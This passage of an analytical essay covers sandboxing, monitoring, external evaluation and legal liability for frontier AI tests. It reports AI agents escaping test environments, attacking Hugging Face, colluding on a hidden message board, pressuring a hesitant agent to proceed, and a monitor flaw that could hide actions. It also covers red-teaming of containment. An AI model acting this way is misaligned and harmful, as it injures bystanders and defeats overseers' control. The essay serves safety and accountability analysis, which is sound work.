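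Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had started working inside the company, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. They have desks, company equipment and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, and staff may talk to them as they would to colleagues. They can't see customer data, confidential exchanges with lawyers or, in general, the design of the models. Anthropic can require METR to remove passages in a few categories fixed in advance, but it can't veto a report. METR may say publicly if it thinks the cuts are excessive.

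Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected that six people can't audit a frontier developer. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he noted that large banks, which Anthropic had used as a comparison, have whole teams of resident examiners. He is right about coverage, since Anthropic's search for further breaches covered about 481 million transcripts, or 80 million for each member of the METR team. But six people who can question staff and choose where to look may still find problems that automated searches miss, and their reports will be more useful if they list what they had no time to examine.

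OpenAI's November agreements are narrower. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but can't ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce has six weeks to study OpenAI's alignment tests and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents, and gave Hugging Face as its example.

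thezvi welcomed the projects but argued that they fell well short of the access Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. The evaluators can't use the company's messaging system, and OpenAI limits whom they may talk to. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired agreed. They may have a grievance, but the restrictions they object to are in the published terms. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. For bystanders this is the most serious omission, because one of those practices is to keep training runs off the internet.

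OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House accord of September 2026. The accord commits six companies to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and a company can satisfy that wording by giving the auditor or evaluator much less than employee-level access.

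Control over publication has been the hardest term to settle. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control in early October, according to two people familiar with the talks. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not seek approval over the full text of reports. Both worry that evaluators could carry trade secrets to a rival. But a trade secret, such as how a model was trained, may also explain a dangerous behaviour.

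Earlier reports give some idea of how such terms work. METR's June report on GPT-5.6 Sol opens with a notice that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which drew on access to internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where marked, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. Such a statement is valuable because readers who can't see the missing passages can still learn whether the evaluator thinks they matter.

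Money also puts pressure on evaluators. Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was Faculty, which belongs to the consulting firm Accenture. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay for the work, and Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess, a standard Accenture does not meet. An evaluator with its own funding is under less financial pressure, but it still needs the developer to invite it back. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that evaluators have to stay on the companies' "good side" because all access is voluntary.

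### Government facilities and accredited ranges

A government evaluator doesn't depend on a developer's fees. Hurel and colleagues report that AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has tested models before release under voluntary agreements, and in 2025 the US government refocused it on national security. But both have needed developers' cooperation to see unreleased models, and AISI's July test showed that a public body can misjudge a connection as badly as a company can.

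A network of government facilities would also have difficulty serving the whole world. Tlaie and Farrell point out that AI has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites in many countries. Without one, each government may want its own tests, and a developer would then have to secure and supervise access for several governments.

Another possibility is an accredited range, which an independent body would inspect against a common security standard before any developer could use it. Developers could then run their riskiest tests at any accredited facility, whoever owns it. No such system appears to exist yet, although several of its parts do. The AEF-1 standard sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, including enough technical access to do the work. Hurel and colleagues propose joint security standards and assessing each evaluator's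 security before granting access. Tlaie and Farrell want national authorities to accredit evaluators.

Anthropic's August rules for outside testers are probably the closest thing to a working standard for containment. But they apply only to tests of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic decides whether a tester has met them. OpenAI promised in August to bring together national institutes, evaluators and other developers to agree on shared practices.

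Accreditation would have helped at Irregular only if the inspectors had tried to reach the internet from inside the range. Even then, a certificate applies only to the network as it was on the day of the inspection, and an engineer can open a connection the following week. An accredited range would need a fresh test before every risky run, with the result sent to the developer. It would also need separate environments for different developers, so that one wrong setting couldn't expose all of them.

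### Who configures, watches and stops a run

Hurel and colleagues make developers responsible for all the technical security controls, such as expiring passwords and secure areas for handling weights. They have developers and evaluators share the contractual duties and nearly all the procedural ones, including staff training and reporting breaches. They assign no tasks to the evaluator alone and none to the cloud host.

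This is reasonable when the main aim is to guard a model on the developer's servers, but it doesn't fit a test in someone else's sandbox, where the evaluator may be the only party able to change the network settings. Shared responsibility can also let problems go unnoticed, as happened with the connection at Irregular. For the most important checks, "joint" should mean that both parties carry them out separately.

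Whoever runs the sandbox should close its network and test from inside that it is closed. Before switching the model on, the developer should run its own test or watch the evaluator's. A developer that supplies the model through an API can enforce this by refusing access until the test succeeds. ITPro reports that Anthropic now blocks outgoing traffic by default on its own computing clusters. With that default, a forgotten setting is more likely to stop a task than to let a model reach an outsider's systems.

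Under an ordinary cloud contract, the host protects the buildings, the hardware and the software that separates customers, while each customer configures the programs it runs. Modal relied on this division when it said that a customer had left its own sandbox exposed. The host usually doesn't know which sites a model is allowed to visit, so it can't judge whether a connection is a mistake. But it could offer a setting that isolates risky runs, and warn both the developer and the evaluator if anyone changes it.

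Monitoring is harder to divide because the parties see different evidence. The evaluator or the host can see traffic leaving the machines, and a developer that supplies the model through an API can see what the model writes. Either party can catch something the other misses. For example, AISI's security staff noticed an unusual transfer of data, while Anthropic found the breaches at Irregular by reading transcripts. Checking both the traffic and the model's output during the run would give the best protection.

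An outside test is less independent if the developer reads every transcript, because it may learn the questions and train its next model to answer them. As a compromise, the developer could run automatic monitoring that alerts both sides to possible attacks on outsiders, while the evaluator withholds the full transcripts until it has published its results. This arrangement would need an exception for emergencies, when the developer's staff need to see what the model has done.

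Of the three powers, the power to stop a run should be the most widely shared. The evaluator can disconnect the machines, the developer can withdraw the model and the host can suspend the account. Each should be able to act without the others' agreement, because stopping a harmless test usually does little harm compared with an attack on a third party. OpenAI's August review of outside testing covers stop conditions and how quickly partners must report an incident. A sensible rule would require the evaluator to tell the developer on the day it stops a run, instead of six days later.

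In-house runs need a similar arrangement, because the company that wants the results also decides whether to stop. Clubic and thezvi describe embedded evaluators' rights to see and publish information, but not a right to halt a run. A developer could give that right to an internal security team that doesn't answer to the researchers, or to an outside evaluator with access to live alerts. In June, OpenAI already had the alert and the means to stop its ExploitGym test, but it lacked someone who had the authority to end the test and no stake in finishing it.

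## How well isolation holds against capable models

On 20 September 2026, a research model in training at OpenAI gained limited internet access from an environment that was supposed to have none. A misconfigured network service caused the breach, and the model used the access to send questions to a public chatbot, according to Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology publication. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic stop that should then have ended the run failed, and the model continued for about two and a half hours until engineers stopped it manually.

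The escape led to OpenAI's 11-day pause, which ended on 1 October, though the company decided not to resume training that model. OpenAI's statement dates the escape to 20 September, while IANS dated it to 2 September. The published accounts mention no damage to outsiders, so the harm was far smaller than at Hugging Face. The incident is still worrying as evidence about isolation, because the boundary and the automatic stop both failed in the same run, even though OpenAI had restructured its containment after the July intrusion and had deliberately taken this model offline.

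Some newer models are also harder to contain because they keep trying when blocked. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that its earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they hit a limit of their sandbox. A newer model, which could work towards a goal for long periods, often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways to act outside the sandbox. The fact that a sandbox contained models that gave up is therefore weak evidence that it will contain more persistent ones.

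### OpenAI's attack on its own containment

After the September escape, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environment. This is red-teaming, an authorised attack meant to find weaknesses before a real attacker does. OpenAI used its strongest models, including the then unreleased GPT-6 Astra Cyber, according to TechCentral.ie.

The agents attacked isolated copies of the infrastructure. Their goals included reaching an outside server, crossing an internal security boundary, and passing information between environments that were meant to be separate. Diario TI reports that they received source code and configuration details. This gave them a large advantage over a model in training, which normally starts out knowing little about the machines around it. Giving the attacker this advantage makes sense because a persistent model may work out much of the same information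 itself. But a copy is a good test only if its settings match those of the live system, and a wrong setting caused the September escape.

Business Standard reported that the agents found flaws in "almost every one" of the services OpenAI had left connected to the outside, which gave them limited forms of internet access. They also broke out of virtual machines and found ways to communicate between machines that should have had no contact. In the statement ETV Bharat reproduced, OpenAI said the agents had found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding their activity from its monitors.

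That leaves room for routes that were hard to use, or easy to use but visible. When a route is visible, outsiders depend on the monitoring and the response to alerts. According to TechCentral.ie, OpenAI says its monitors currently catch every attempt to get around its security. They also caught the September model, but it stayed online for more than two hours.

OpenAI patched the flaws, reported them to the affected vendors and tightened its network restrictions. It contributed fixes to several open-source projects, including the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that many servers use. It also added monitoring for models that try to collaborate, as Engadget reported.

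The agents found fewer vulnerabilities as the campaign went on, according to Diario TI. This may be because few were left, or because these agents had found all they could. A stronger attacker might find more, and OpenAI expects future models to discover weaknesses that nobody knows about today. It has reserved computing power to keep the attacks going.

### What outsiders have confirmed

Public security records support part of OpenAI's account. The serious flaw it reported in Brotli, a data-compression library developed by Google and used in many internet programs, was real. Brotli's maintainers released corrected versions on 21 October. A day later, researchers at the security company Imperva said they had exploited the flaw in uncorrected software, Diario TI reported. This evidence doesn't show that OpenAI's containment now works.

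METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August, with access to code, documents and some technical staff. They found several new vulnerabilities in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. One of these vulnerabilities could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The researchers also estimated that the system could monitor only about 75% to 94% of the traffic from agents running inside OpenAI on GPT-5.5 or stronger models, as CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* reported.

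OpenAI says it has patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but neither group has verified the patches. Their review covered the monitoring system as it existed on or before 21 July, so it can't show whether the containment OpenAI described in October works. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the reviewers could not independently disclose what it had removed. No outside body appears to have published a test of the October barriers.

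### When layers fail together

OpenAI relies on several barriers to back one another up, but the protection they provide depends on how independently they fail. As an invented example, suppose a run has three barriers, each with a 1 in 100 chance of failing, and the failure of one makes the others no more likely to fail. All three fail together in 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 of runs, or one in a million. Over 10,000 runs, the chance of at least one escape is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^10,000, or about 1%.

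The three barriers might also share a weakness, such as an administrator's password that works on all of them. If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding and using it on each run, the chance of at least one escape over 10,000 runs rises to about 64%.

| Arrangement | Chance of escape in one run | Chance of at least one escape in 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent barriers | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1% |
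| Three barriers and a shared weakness that appears once in 10,000 runs | About 1 in 9,900 | About 64% |
| Four barriers and the same shared weakness | About 1 in 10,000 | About 63% |
| Three barriers and a shared weakness that appears once in 1,000,000 runs | About 1 in 500,000 | About 2% |

Adding a fourth barrier barely reduces the risk if the weakness that defeats the other three also defeats it. Making that weakness a hundred times rarer removes most of the risk, so a developer should look for weaknesses its barriers share before it builds another one.

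Barriers that share services, software or staff can fail together. Before the Hugging Face intrusion, many sandboxes used one package service, so a flaw in that service weakened all of them. OpenAI has since removed shared services that it considered potentially vulnerable and reduced standing privileges, which are permissions an account holds even when it doesn't need them. If two barriers use the same compression library, a flaw in the library may defeat both. A team that misunderstands a setting may also get it wrong on both barriers.

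Barriers can also be partly dependent, because a model that breaks through the first may gain a password or learn how the network is arranged. If each of the other two then fails half the time, all three fail in one run out of 400.

The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent, which was not true in July. TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* reports that METR and Redwood found 1,200 agents had exchanged about 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. If an agent gets halfway out and leaves notes, the next one can start from there, so later runs are more likely to escape than earlier ones, and an agent that has escaped can help hundreds of others do the same.

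OpenAI traced this communication to training. The more severe forms became more common during a training run that contributed to the prototype that produced most of the July activity. The company believes the behaviour began when models that had learned to work in teams also did so where they had no permission.

Developers can't measure a barrier's failure rate once and rely on it afterwards, because a stronger model may find a weakness that earlier models missed. The incident counts made public so far don't provide a failure rate either. Tom's Hardware cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. That total includes failed attempts and tests that deliberately pushed models to misbehave, so it isn't a count of escapes.

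### Monitoring, training and task design

OpenAI concluded in November that developers should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. Much of the support for this view comes from OpenAI's own re-examination of the July intrusion.

The models in that test ran without the system prompt and harness that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions, and a harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its work. After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation of how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. OpenAI found that the rate can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with that system prompt and harness.

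A hundredfold reduction is a large improvement to get from measures OpenAI already had. But the word "can" suggests a best case, and the remaining danger depends on the starting rate. If a model tried to break into nearby systems in one run out of ten, a hundredfold reduction would still leave ten attempts in 10,000 runs. The production conditions might also make the model attack its assigned practice target less forcefully, and the test would then underestimate its skill. Developers should compare the model's scores under both conditions before relying on this measure.

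OpenAI also checked its newer monitoring against the July activity. It says the system running by late August would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. In this system, detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each small piece of text, and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators. The investigators examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the sequence of events for behaviour such as unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards.

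A day's warning might have prevented the break-in if staff had acted on it. Earlier warnings had not prevented it. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July but resumed its cyber evaluations within days. OpenAI also made this assessment knowing what had happened, and for its wider review it had improved a monitor specifically to recognise the behaviour seen in the incident. A better test would use incidents the monitor's designers had never seen. It would also count false alarms, because staff who receive too many may start to dismiss real alarms.

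Monitoring a model's written reasoning can also fail if training penalises the model whenever it writes about cheating, because it may learn to cheat without writing about it. OpenAI therefore recommends hiding the model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control* warned in August that misbehaviour may become harder to detect as models get smarter. Monitoring could therefore become less effective as models get better at breaking containment.

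The design of the tasks also mattered. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by an OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. The agents were therefore about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as one that a model had solved before. Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress told the publication Cybersecurity Dive that researchers had essentially triggered the incident by assigning roughly 200 impossible tasks.

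That may overstate the case, because a task that no model has solved may just be very hard, and developers need hard tasks to find the limits of a new model. The agents that drove the incident also used unusually high reasoning effort, and the 93% figure can't separate the influence of the tasks from that of the extra effort. It is still a strong reason to check unsolved tasks before a run and to watch more closely when a model attempts them.

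Developers can also give a model an acceptable way to stop. OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that assess how a model did a task as well as whether it succeeded. These graders reward the model for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely when necessary. The reward has to depend on the model being right, or the model may learn to give up on hard tasks it could have solved. Developers can check whether it is right by mixing tasks known to be impossible with tasks known to be possible.

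Training can also change how a model responds to other agents. In July, some agents recognised that the attack on Hugging Face was wrong and left the group. Another hesitated because it had no authority to harm an outside system, then went ahead after a second agent set a six-minute deadline and told it to proceed. OpenAI is now training models to distrust instructions from agents with no authority to give them. But when hundreds of copies of a model are running, one that keeps attacking can still hurt someone, even if most behave well.

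OpenAI's findings help explain the July incident, and the company had little to gain from admitting that it had left existing protections out of the test. But the findings are much weaker evidence of how well the same measures will work next time, because OpenAI produced them itself after it knew the outcome, and a new model may misbehave in ways that the company's monitors and graders don't detect.

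In the invented example above, monitoring that stopped nine out of ten escapes before they did harm would cut the 64% risk to about 10%. That assumes an escaped model doesn't disable the monitoring. A model with administrator access to the surrounding machines might be able to, so the monitoring and the power to stop a run need to be on systems the model can't reach.

### What a safety case for a run would have to establish

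A developer needs a way to judge all these protections together before it starts a run. One way is a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, treat as an argument that a system is "acceptably safe to deploy". The method comes from industries where failures can kill people. A safety case made only at deployment would have come too late for most of the 2026 incidents, but *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already applied the method to development, including training.

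OpenAI adopted a similar position eight days after the September escape. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The paper described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and said they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings its own complexity.

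A useful safety case would begin with a claim specific enough to test, such as that a given model, attempting a given set of tasks on a given network, will not reach anyone else's systems. Shortly before the run, the developer would then have to try to get out from inside the sandbox to show that the network is set up as planned. It would also need evidence that the boundary can withstand an attacker at least as capable as the model.

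This is especially difficult in training because the model changes during the run. An argument that was sound in the first week may be wrong by the fourth. OpenAI's guidelines therefore recommend repeated red-teaming with checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training. The red team should attack the sandbox, the infrastructure around it and every service the model could reach. These attacks could also go wrong, so the guidelines call for a safety analysis of them too.

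A safety case can't rest on a long record of uneventful runs alone. To be 95% confident that escapes happen less than once in 10,000 runs, a developer would need about 30,000 independent runs without one. For a rate below one in a million, it would need about three million. The runs would also have to be similar, so the record would be a poor guide to a much stronger model. The safety case must therefore also give reasons to expect that the barriers would fail independently, list the services, accounts, software and staff they share, and provide evidence that runs can't pass information to one another.

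The developer would have to show that monitoring covers the whole run, that alerts reach someone with authority to act, and that the mechanism for stopping the run works. A rehearsal on a harmless run might have exposed the fault in OpenAI's automatic stop before September. The guidelines recommend an automatic pause for dangerous behaviour and tamper-proof storage for the record of what each agent did. If a model can alter that record, investigators can't rely on it.

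The safety case should also cover the tasks and the training. The developer would need to check that the model can complete the tasks or safely decline them, and that the grader doesn't reward it for getting around restrictions. OpenAI recommends reviewing training data for such problems, with AI agents and by hand. It also advises developers to track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and to set thresholds at which they would block further progress. Without that check, good behaviour during a test could give false reassurance about behaviour elsewhere.

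The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. In October, OpenAI said it also uses safety cases to decide whether frontier evaluations can proceed. This matters because the Hugging Face intrusion began in an evaluation.

Someone other than the team that wants the results should review the argument and decide in advance which findings would stop the run. The reviewer also needs a standard for "acceptably safe". Engineers may be able to estimate the chance that a model will reach an outsider, but that estimate doesn't determine how much risk a developer may impose on people who never agreed to it.

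## The duty of care toward bystanders

People impose small risks on one another every day without asking permission, as when they drive. But drivers face about as much danger from other drivers as they create, and they all get to use the roads. The legal scholar George Fletcher argued in 1972 that people owe compensation when they expose others to much greater risks than they face in return. The July test created that kind of risk, since nothing Hugging Face was doing could have led to a break-in at OpenAI.

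Bystanders also can't refuse the risk. In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* criticised developers for building powerful models in secret, which exposes the public to risk without its knowledge or consent. A website owner who doesn't know about a test can't prepare for it by changing passwords or watching the logs more closely that week.

Steven Adler, writing in Transformer, compares AI testing to test flights. The comparison fits the case of bystanders well, because people under a falling aeroplane did not choose to fly and had no warning to take cover. US aviation rules reduce the danger by confining test flights to open water or sparsely populated areas. The closest equivalent in AI testing is a sandbox with no live connection.

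Bystanders do benefit from the tests. If a developer learns before release that its model can break into hospital networks, it can restrict the model, which makes patients safer. Hugging Face also benefited directly: Lewis Silkin, a British law firm, reports that after the intrusion OpenAI admitted the company to a programme that lets trusted security teams use its models. But a later benefit doesn't replace prior consent, and the public can get most of these benefits from tests that never reach other people's computers.

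The people who run public services have duties too. Agents in the July intrusion used credentials that someone had left exposed online, and a Modal customer had left a container open. Criminals could have exploited the same mistakes. OpenAI's leaders have argued that society should become resilient to AI as it did to cars through better roads and seat-belt laws, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026).

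That is a good reason for website owners to improve their security, but it doesn't excuse a developer whose model gets in. The agents also used previously undiscovered flaws, which no owner could have repaired. A police tip line has to accept messages from strangers, so the Philadelphia police could not have restricted access to theirs.

Defenders may also have worse tools than the developer. When Hugging Face's staff tried to use commercial frontier models to analyse the attack, the providers' safeguards blocked their requests. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) pointed out that these safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, while the attacking models ran with their refusals turned off.

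### What a bystander would have to prove

In the US and England, a bystander would most naturally sue for negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. The bystander would have to prove that the developer owed them a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that courts compensate that kind of harm.

Courts readily recognise a duty to avoid physically injuring strangers, but are more cautious about other kinds of harm. *AI on AI incidents*, from the mediation and arbitration company JAMS, describes a difficulty in disputes between parties who never expected to interact. The lack of expectation alone shouldn't defeat a claim, since a driver owes a duty of care to pedestrians without expecting to meet any particular one. For a duty to exist, the developer needs only to foresee that someone like the victim could get hurt.

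Whether a developer breached its duty depends on what a reasonable developer would have done. In *When AI Becomes The Hacker*, Zick (2026) argued that negligence law fits the Hugging Face case better than hacking law. OpenAI had chosen to turn off safety filters and run models with offensive skills in an environment that didn't contain them. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said more broadly in NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) that nobody should build or test dangerous things "without proper safeguards".

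Bonta compared AI to cars and toys, but a carmaker may remove the airbags for a crash test if it keeps people out of the test hall. By the same reasoning, switching off a model's refusals isn't negligent in itself. The stronger complaint against OpenAI is that it switched them off behind a single weak barrier and kept going after the June alert.

A bystander may struggle to prove any of this because the developer holds the evidence. In an article for the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, Ramakrishnan proposes letting a jury decide such a case without further evidence of carelessness if the model behaved much like a criminal or clearly failed to perform as safely as people could expect. Courts already do something similar for products that malfunction. The break-in alone would then be enough to get Hugging Face's case to a jury.

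The intrusion wouldn't have happened without OpenAI's test. But OpenAI could dispute causation by arguing that the software supplier's flaw, the victim's poor security or the model's own choices contributed so much that the company shouldn't have to pay. California largely rules out the last argument. A defendant there generally can't escape civil liability solely because its AI acted autonomously, according to Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026). A victim's own carelessness usually reduces the compensation instead of ending the claim.

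Causation is harder to prove when several developers' models contribute to a harm. In the AI Security Institute's July test, GPT-5.6 Sol reused a credential that another developer's agent had left in public. If the use of that credential had harmed someone, a court would have needed both developers' logs to determine each one's part in causing the harm.

### Financial loss without physical damage

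The last element, damage, may be the hardest to prove. Schneier (2026) reported in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* that the customer content the agents reached consisted of five datasets apparently connected with the test. OpenAI's later account was longer but still described no injuries or destroyed equipment. Hugging Face's main loss was probably the work of investigating the attack, replacing credentials and securing its systems.

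Courts usually refuse to compensate pure economic loss in negligence, meaning financial loss that doesn't result from injury to a person or damage to property. In a 1965 English case, cattle auctioneers claimed that a foot-and-mouth virus had escaped from a research institute and led the authorities to close their markets. The judge held that the institute would owe a duty to farmers whose cattle might catch the disease, but not to the auctioneers, who had lost only business. In 2019, California's Supreme Court similarly rejected claims by businesses that had lost income after a huge gas leak drove residents away.

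Judges fear that without this rule, one mistake could produce claims from an unlimited number of people. The fear is reasonable for AI, since an attack on a shared code library could delay thousands of companies. But the rule also excludes some direct victims, who lost time but suffered no property damage. The Philadelphia police had to deal with an invented tip, and a GitHub maintainer had to work out whether a proposed change was malicious.

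If a model deletes a company's data, the company has a better claim, at least where a court treats the data as property. Ramakrishnan would extend the duty of care to economic and emotional injury when a model behaves much like a serious human wrongdoer. The duty would then cover a break-in or a fraud without making the developer pay for every delay the model causes.

### Deciding which precautions are owed

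A developer with a duty of care doesn't have to take every possible precaution. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested a test in a case about a barge that had broken loose in New York harbour. He compared the burden of a precaution, *B*, with the probability of the accident, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*. If *B* is less than *P* × *L*, a defendant who didn't take the precaution was negligent.

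When several precautions are available, each should count only for the risk it removes. In an example with invented figures, a developer plans a month of cyber tests that, without precautions, have a 2% chance of breaking into an outsider's systems. It can add three precautions, one after another.

| Precaution | Cost | Chance of a break-in, before and after | Average harm avoided if a break-in costs $4 million | Average harm avoided if it costs $400 million |
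|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check from inside the sandbox that the network is closed | $10,000 | 2% to 0.5% | $60,000 | $6 million |
| Second barrier with live monitoring | $100,000 | 0.5% to 0.1% | $16,000 | $1.6 million |
| Air gap | $1 million | 0.1% to 0.01% | $3,600 | $360,000 |

If the likely victim is a small company and the loss would be $4 million, the duty of care requires only the check. If the model might disrupt a hospital network and the loss would be $400 million, the duty also requires the second barrier. The air gap is worth its cost only if the loss would exceed about $1.1 billion. The check is so cheap that the duty requires it whenever a break-in would cost more than about $670,000.

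More capable models raise the probability of harm and the size of the loss, so a precaution that was optional for one model may be compulsory for the next. Developers have to count harm to everyone, including people they will never hear from, and weigh it against the burden of precautions, which includes delay to useful research.

Under the formula, a developer that carries out the check in the $4 million case has done all it owes bystanders. There is still a 0.5% chance of a break-in each month, or $20,000 of average monthly harm, and the victim has to bear any loss. Leaving the loss with the victim may be efficient for society as a whole, but it doesn't answer Fletcher's objection, because the developer is the one who gets the results.

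### What developers can now foresee

There were signs before July 2026 that a model could break out of a test and into another company, though a developer could have said with some justification that nobody had seen it happen. In *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, seldo noted that the ExploitGym paper, published on 11 May and co-written by OpenAI staff, had described agents searching beyond the weakness they were supposed to attack. GPT-5.5 retrieved the hidden text 210 times, but 90 of those didn't count because it had used a flaw other than the assigned one.

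That result made it foreseeable that agents would take unplanned routes to a target, but it is weaker evidence that they would leave the test network. OpenAI's own warnings from May and June supplied much of the missing evidence. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on those warnings in alleging that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". No court has yet decided whether it was.

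Mishcon de Reya pointed out that later developers will find it much harder to claim they were surprised. Lewis Silkin reported that OpenAI said it expected such incidents to become more common as models' cyber skills spread. A developer that now runs a reduced-safeguard test without checking the network would be ignoring a specific danger known across the industry.

The companies' new rules may also raise the standard of reasonable care. OpenAI's ban on live internet access in frontier training is evidence that a leading developer can train its models without it. A bystander could cite the ban against a rival that kept its models connected. The ban would be less useful against OpenAI over the July intrusion, because US courts generally don't accept a later repair as proof of earlier negligence. Otherwise, companies might hesitate to make repairs.

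Common practice doesn't settle whether a developer took reasonable care. In 1932 Hand heard a case about tugboats that had lost their barges in a storm. The tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, and few tug owners supplied radios at the time. Hand still found the owners at fault, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. So OpenAI's response to California's lawsuit, that every major AI lab has identified the same problem, would be only a partial defence.

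*We should push for no fault liability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns that when liability depends on foresight, a developer may prefer not to collect evidence of danger because it can become evidence of negligence. The lawyers Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, nevertheless told companies to record the risk assessment, the containment and the approver for each test with reduced safeguards. Such a record helps a developer that took the risk seriously, but it could be damaging if it shows that the company identified a danger and did nothing.

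### Liability without negligence

For some activities, the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness. This is called strict liability, and its classic English case is *Rylands v Fletcher*, which the House of Lords decided in 1868. A mill owner named Rylands hired contractors to build a reservoir. They failed to seal old mine shafts beneath it, and the water flooded a neighbour's mine. Rylands had not been careless himself, but he had to pay because he had collected something on his land that was likely to do damage if it escaped.

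The resemblance to an escaping model is obvious, but the rule may not help a bystander much in England, where courts have since confined it to exceptionally dangerous and unusual uses of land, and to damage to other people's land. A company whose database a model copied has suffered no damage to its land.

American courts apply a broader version to "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting with dynamite. They often consult the Restatements, which are influential summaries of US law by the American Law Institute. The second Restatement, from the 1970s, lists six considerations:

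- how high the risk is
- how serious the harm could be
- whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk
- how common the activity is
- whether it suits its location
- whether its value to the community outweighs the danger

The third Restatement reduces these to two conditions. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use.

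In *Your AI Breaks It?*, law professor Gabriel Weil compares frontier AI development to a neighbour's pet tiger, whose owner must pay for a bite however careful they were. He wants courts to apply the same rule to frontier AI developers. His proposal covers training as well as release, as he explained in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024). It would therefore apply to most of the 2026 incidents.

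Strict liability is attractive mainly because the developer would pay for the risk that the Hand formula leaves with bystanders. It would then have a reason to find precautions that no court has thought of, or to run fewer dangerous tests. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, adds that judges and juries wouldn't have to study the latest research to decide what reasonable care meant. British law already applies strict liability to Adler's falling aeroplane, since the owner generally has to pay for material damage on the ground even if no one proves negligence.

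But the doctrine traditionally covers physical harm, as Porcaro concedes, and most of the known losses are financial or involve data. Weil himself accepts that applying the doctrine to software development would significantly extend the law. Porcaro thinks courts might stretch it, especially if a cyberattack caused injuries.

Another problem for strict liability is that it requires a danger that reasonable care can't eliminate. Most of the 2026 incidents would not have happened if someone had removed or checked an internet connection, so they look more like ordinary negligence. The argument for strict liability is better for the most capable models, which may get through barriers that a careful developer had good reason to trust.

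Critics also worry about the effect on innovation. In *The case for AI liability*, Weil (2025) reports the legal scholar Kevin Frazier's argument that differing state liability rules would hold back innovation and hurt smaller developers, and that AI's norms were too new for courts to rely on existing tort law. Weil replied that a ban on state rules would replace emerging accountability with a vacuum. A more specific danger is that developers might run fewer safety tests. But if they also had to pay for harm after release, a test that revealed a danger early could save them money.

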